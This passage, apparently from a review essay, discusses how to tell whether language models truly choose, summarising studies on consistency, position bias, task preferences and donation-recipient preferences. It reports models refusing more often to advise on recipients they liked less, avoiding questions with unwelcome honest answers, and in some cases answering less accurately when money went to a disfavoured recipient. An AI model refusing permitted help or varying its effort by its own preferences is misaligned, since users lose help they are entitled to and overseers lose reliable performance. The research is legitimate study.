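The table compares these measures for five systems that could write a poem (score 3), write a summary (score 2) or do a sum (score 1). The spread and empowerment columns cover a choice between the poem and the summary. The action is naming a task, and the result is the task the system has to do. The cycles column covers all three pairs of tasks, with the options in random order.

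| System | Spread | Empowerment | Chance of a cycle | Does its pick depend on the scores? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the higher score | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% | Yes |
| Samples from the scores at a temperature of 1 | 0.84 bits | 1 bit | 13% | Yes |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 25% | No |
| Picks whichever task comes first | 0 bits | 1 bit | 25% | No |
| Picks the higher score, but gets the poem whatever it picks | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% | Yes |

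The coin has the largest spread, although it evaluates nothing. Empowerment is the same for the first four systems because they have the same two actions available. The last system has no empowerment, but like Jones, it still decides based on its own evaluation.

The test for cycles works best here, but it isn't sufficient. A system that always picked the task whose name came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle, even though it ignored what the tasks were worth. To show that an outcome depends on an evaluation, you have to change the evaluation and check whether the outcome changes. Gilg and colleagues came close to this by steering along their preference vector, but removing the vector left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged, so it's still unclear what the model's normal choices depend on.

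### Do models choose consistently?

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. All the models consistently favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their preferences rarely formed cycles, and every model was averse to risk. This is good evidence that the models choose in the minimal sense, which is that the outcome depends on the options' features.

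The models did much worse when the options were identical. A model with no reason to prefer either option should pick each position half the time, but several models almost always picked the same one. On a scale where 1 means equal probabilities and 0 means certainty, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. A very predictable answer may not reflect any preference between the options. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias has no economic cost when the options are the same.

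Adding a third investment that was worse than both originals also changed the models' odds of choosing one original over the other. On a similar scale, where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.122 to 0.920. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks or questions and start on the one they picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, picking them over otherwise similar questions about 14% of the time by the study's estimate.

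More capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation was still −0.60 after Wang and colleagues excluded six models that strongly favoured one position, but on professional tasks the remaining correlation was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. But the cause matters here, because when a model always picks the first option, its choices don't depend on the tasks and so aren't bad evaluations of them.

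Wang and colleagues argue that the choices reveal real preferences because the models have to do the work they pick. This makes the choices less hypothetical, but a model has a reason to choose carefully only if the choice of task matters to it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

In another part of the study, each model wrote 20 essays on any topic, in any style. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common topics. The models could write almost anything but mostly wrote similar essays, so the number of options was a poor guide to the variety of results. When Wang and colleagues gave other models free time with a web browser and other tools, those models chose more varied activities, such as drawing fractals or reading astronomy news.

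A preference can also influence one kind of behaviour and not another. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested which of 72 possible donation recipients five leading models preferred. The models gave nearly the same ranking whether they compared two recipients at a time or ranked a list (correlations of 0.91–0.92). In separate conversations, they advised users to donate to the recipients they preferred (0.94–0.98), and they more often refused to give advice about recipients they liked less (0.57–0.83).

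Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On complex, multi-step tasks, preferences had no detectable effect. The strong result for donation advice is not very surprising, since asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The weaker results are more informative because they show that a model can have a consistent preference that has little or no effect on how well it performs a task.
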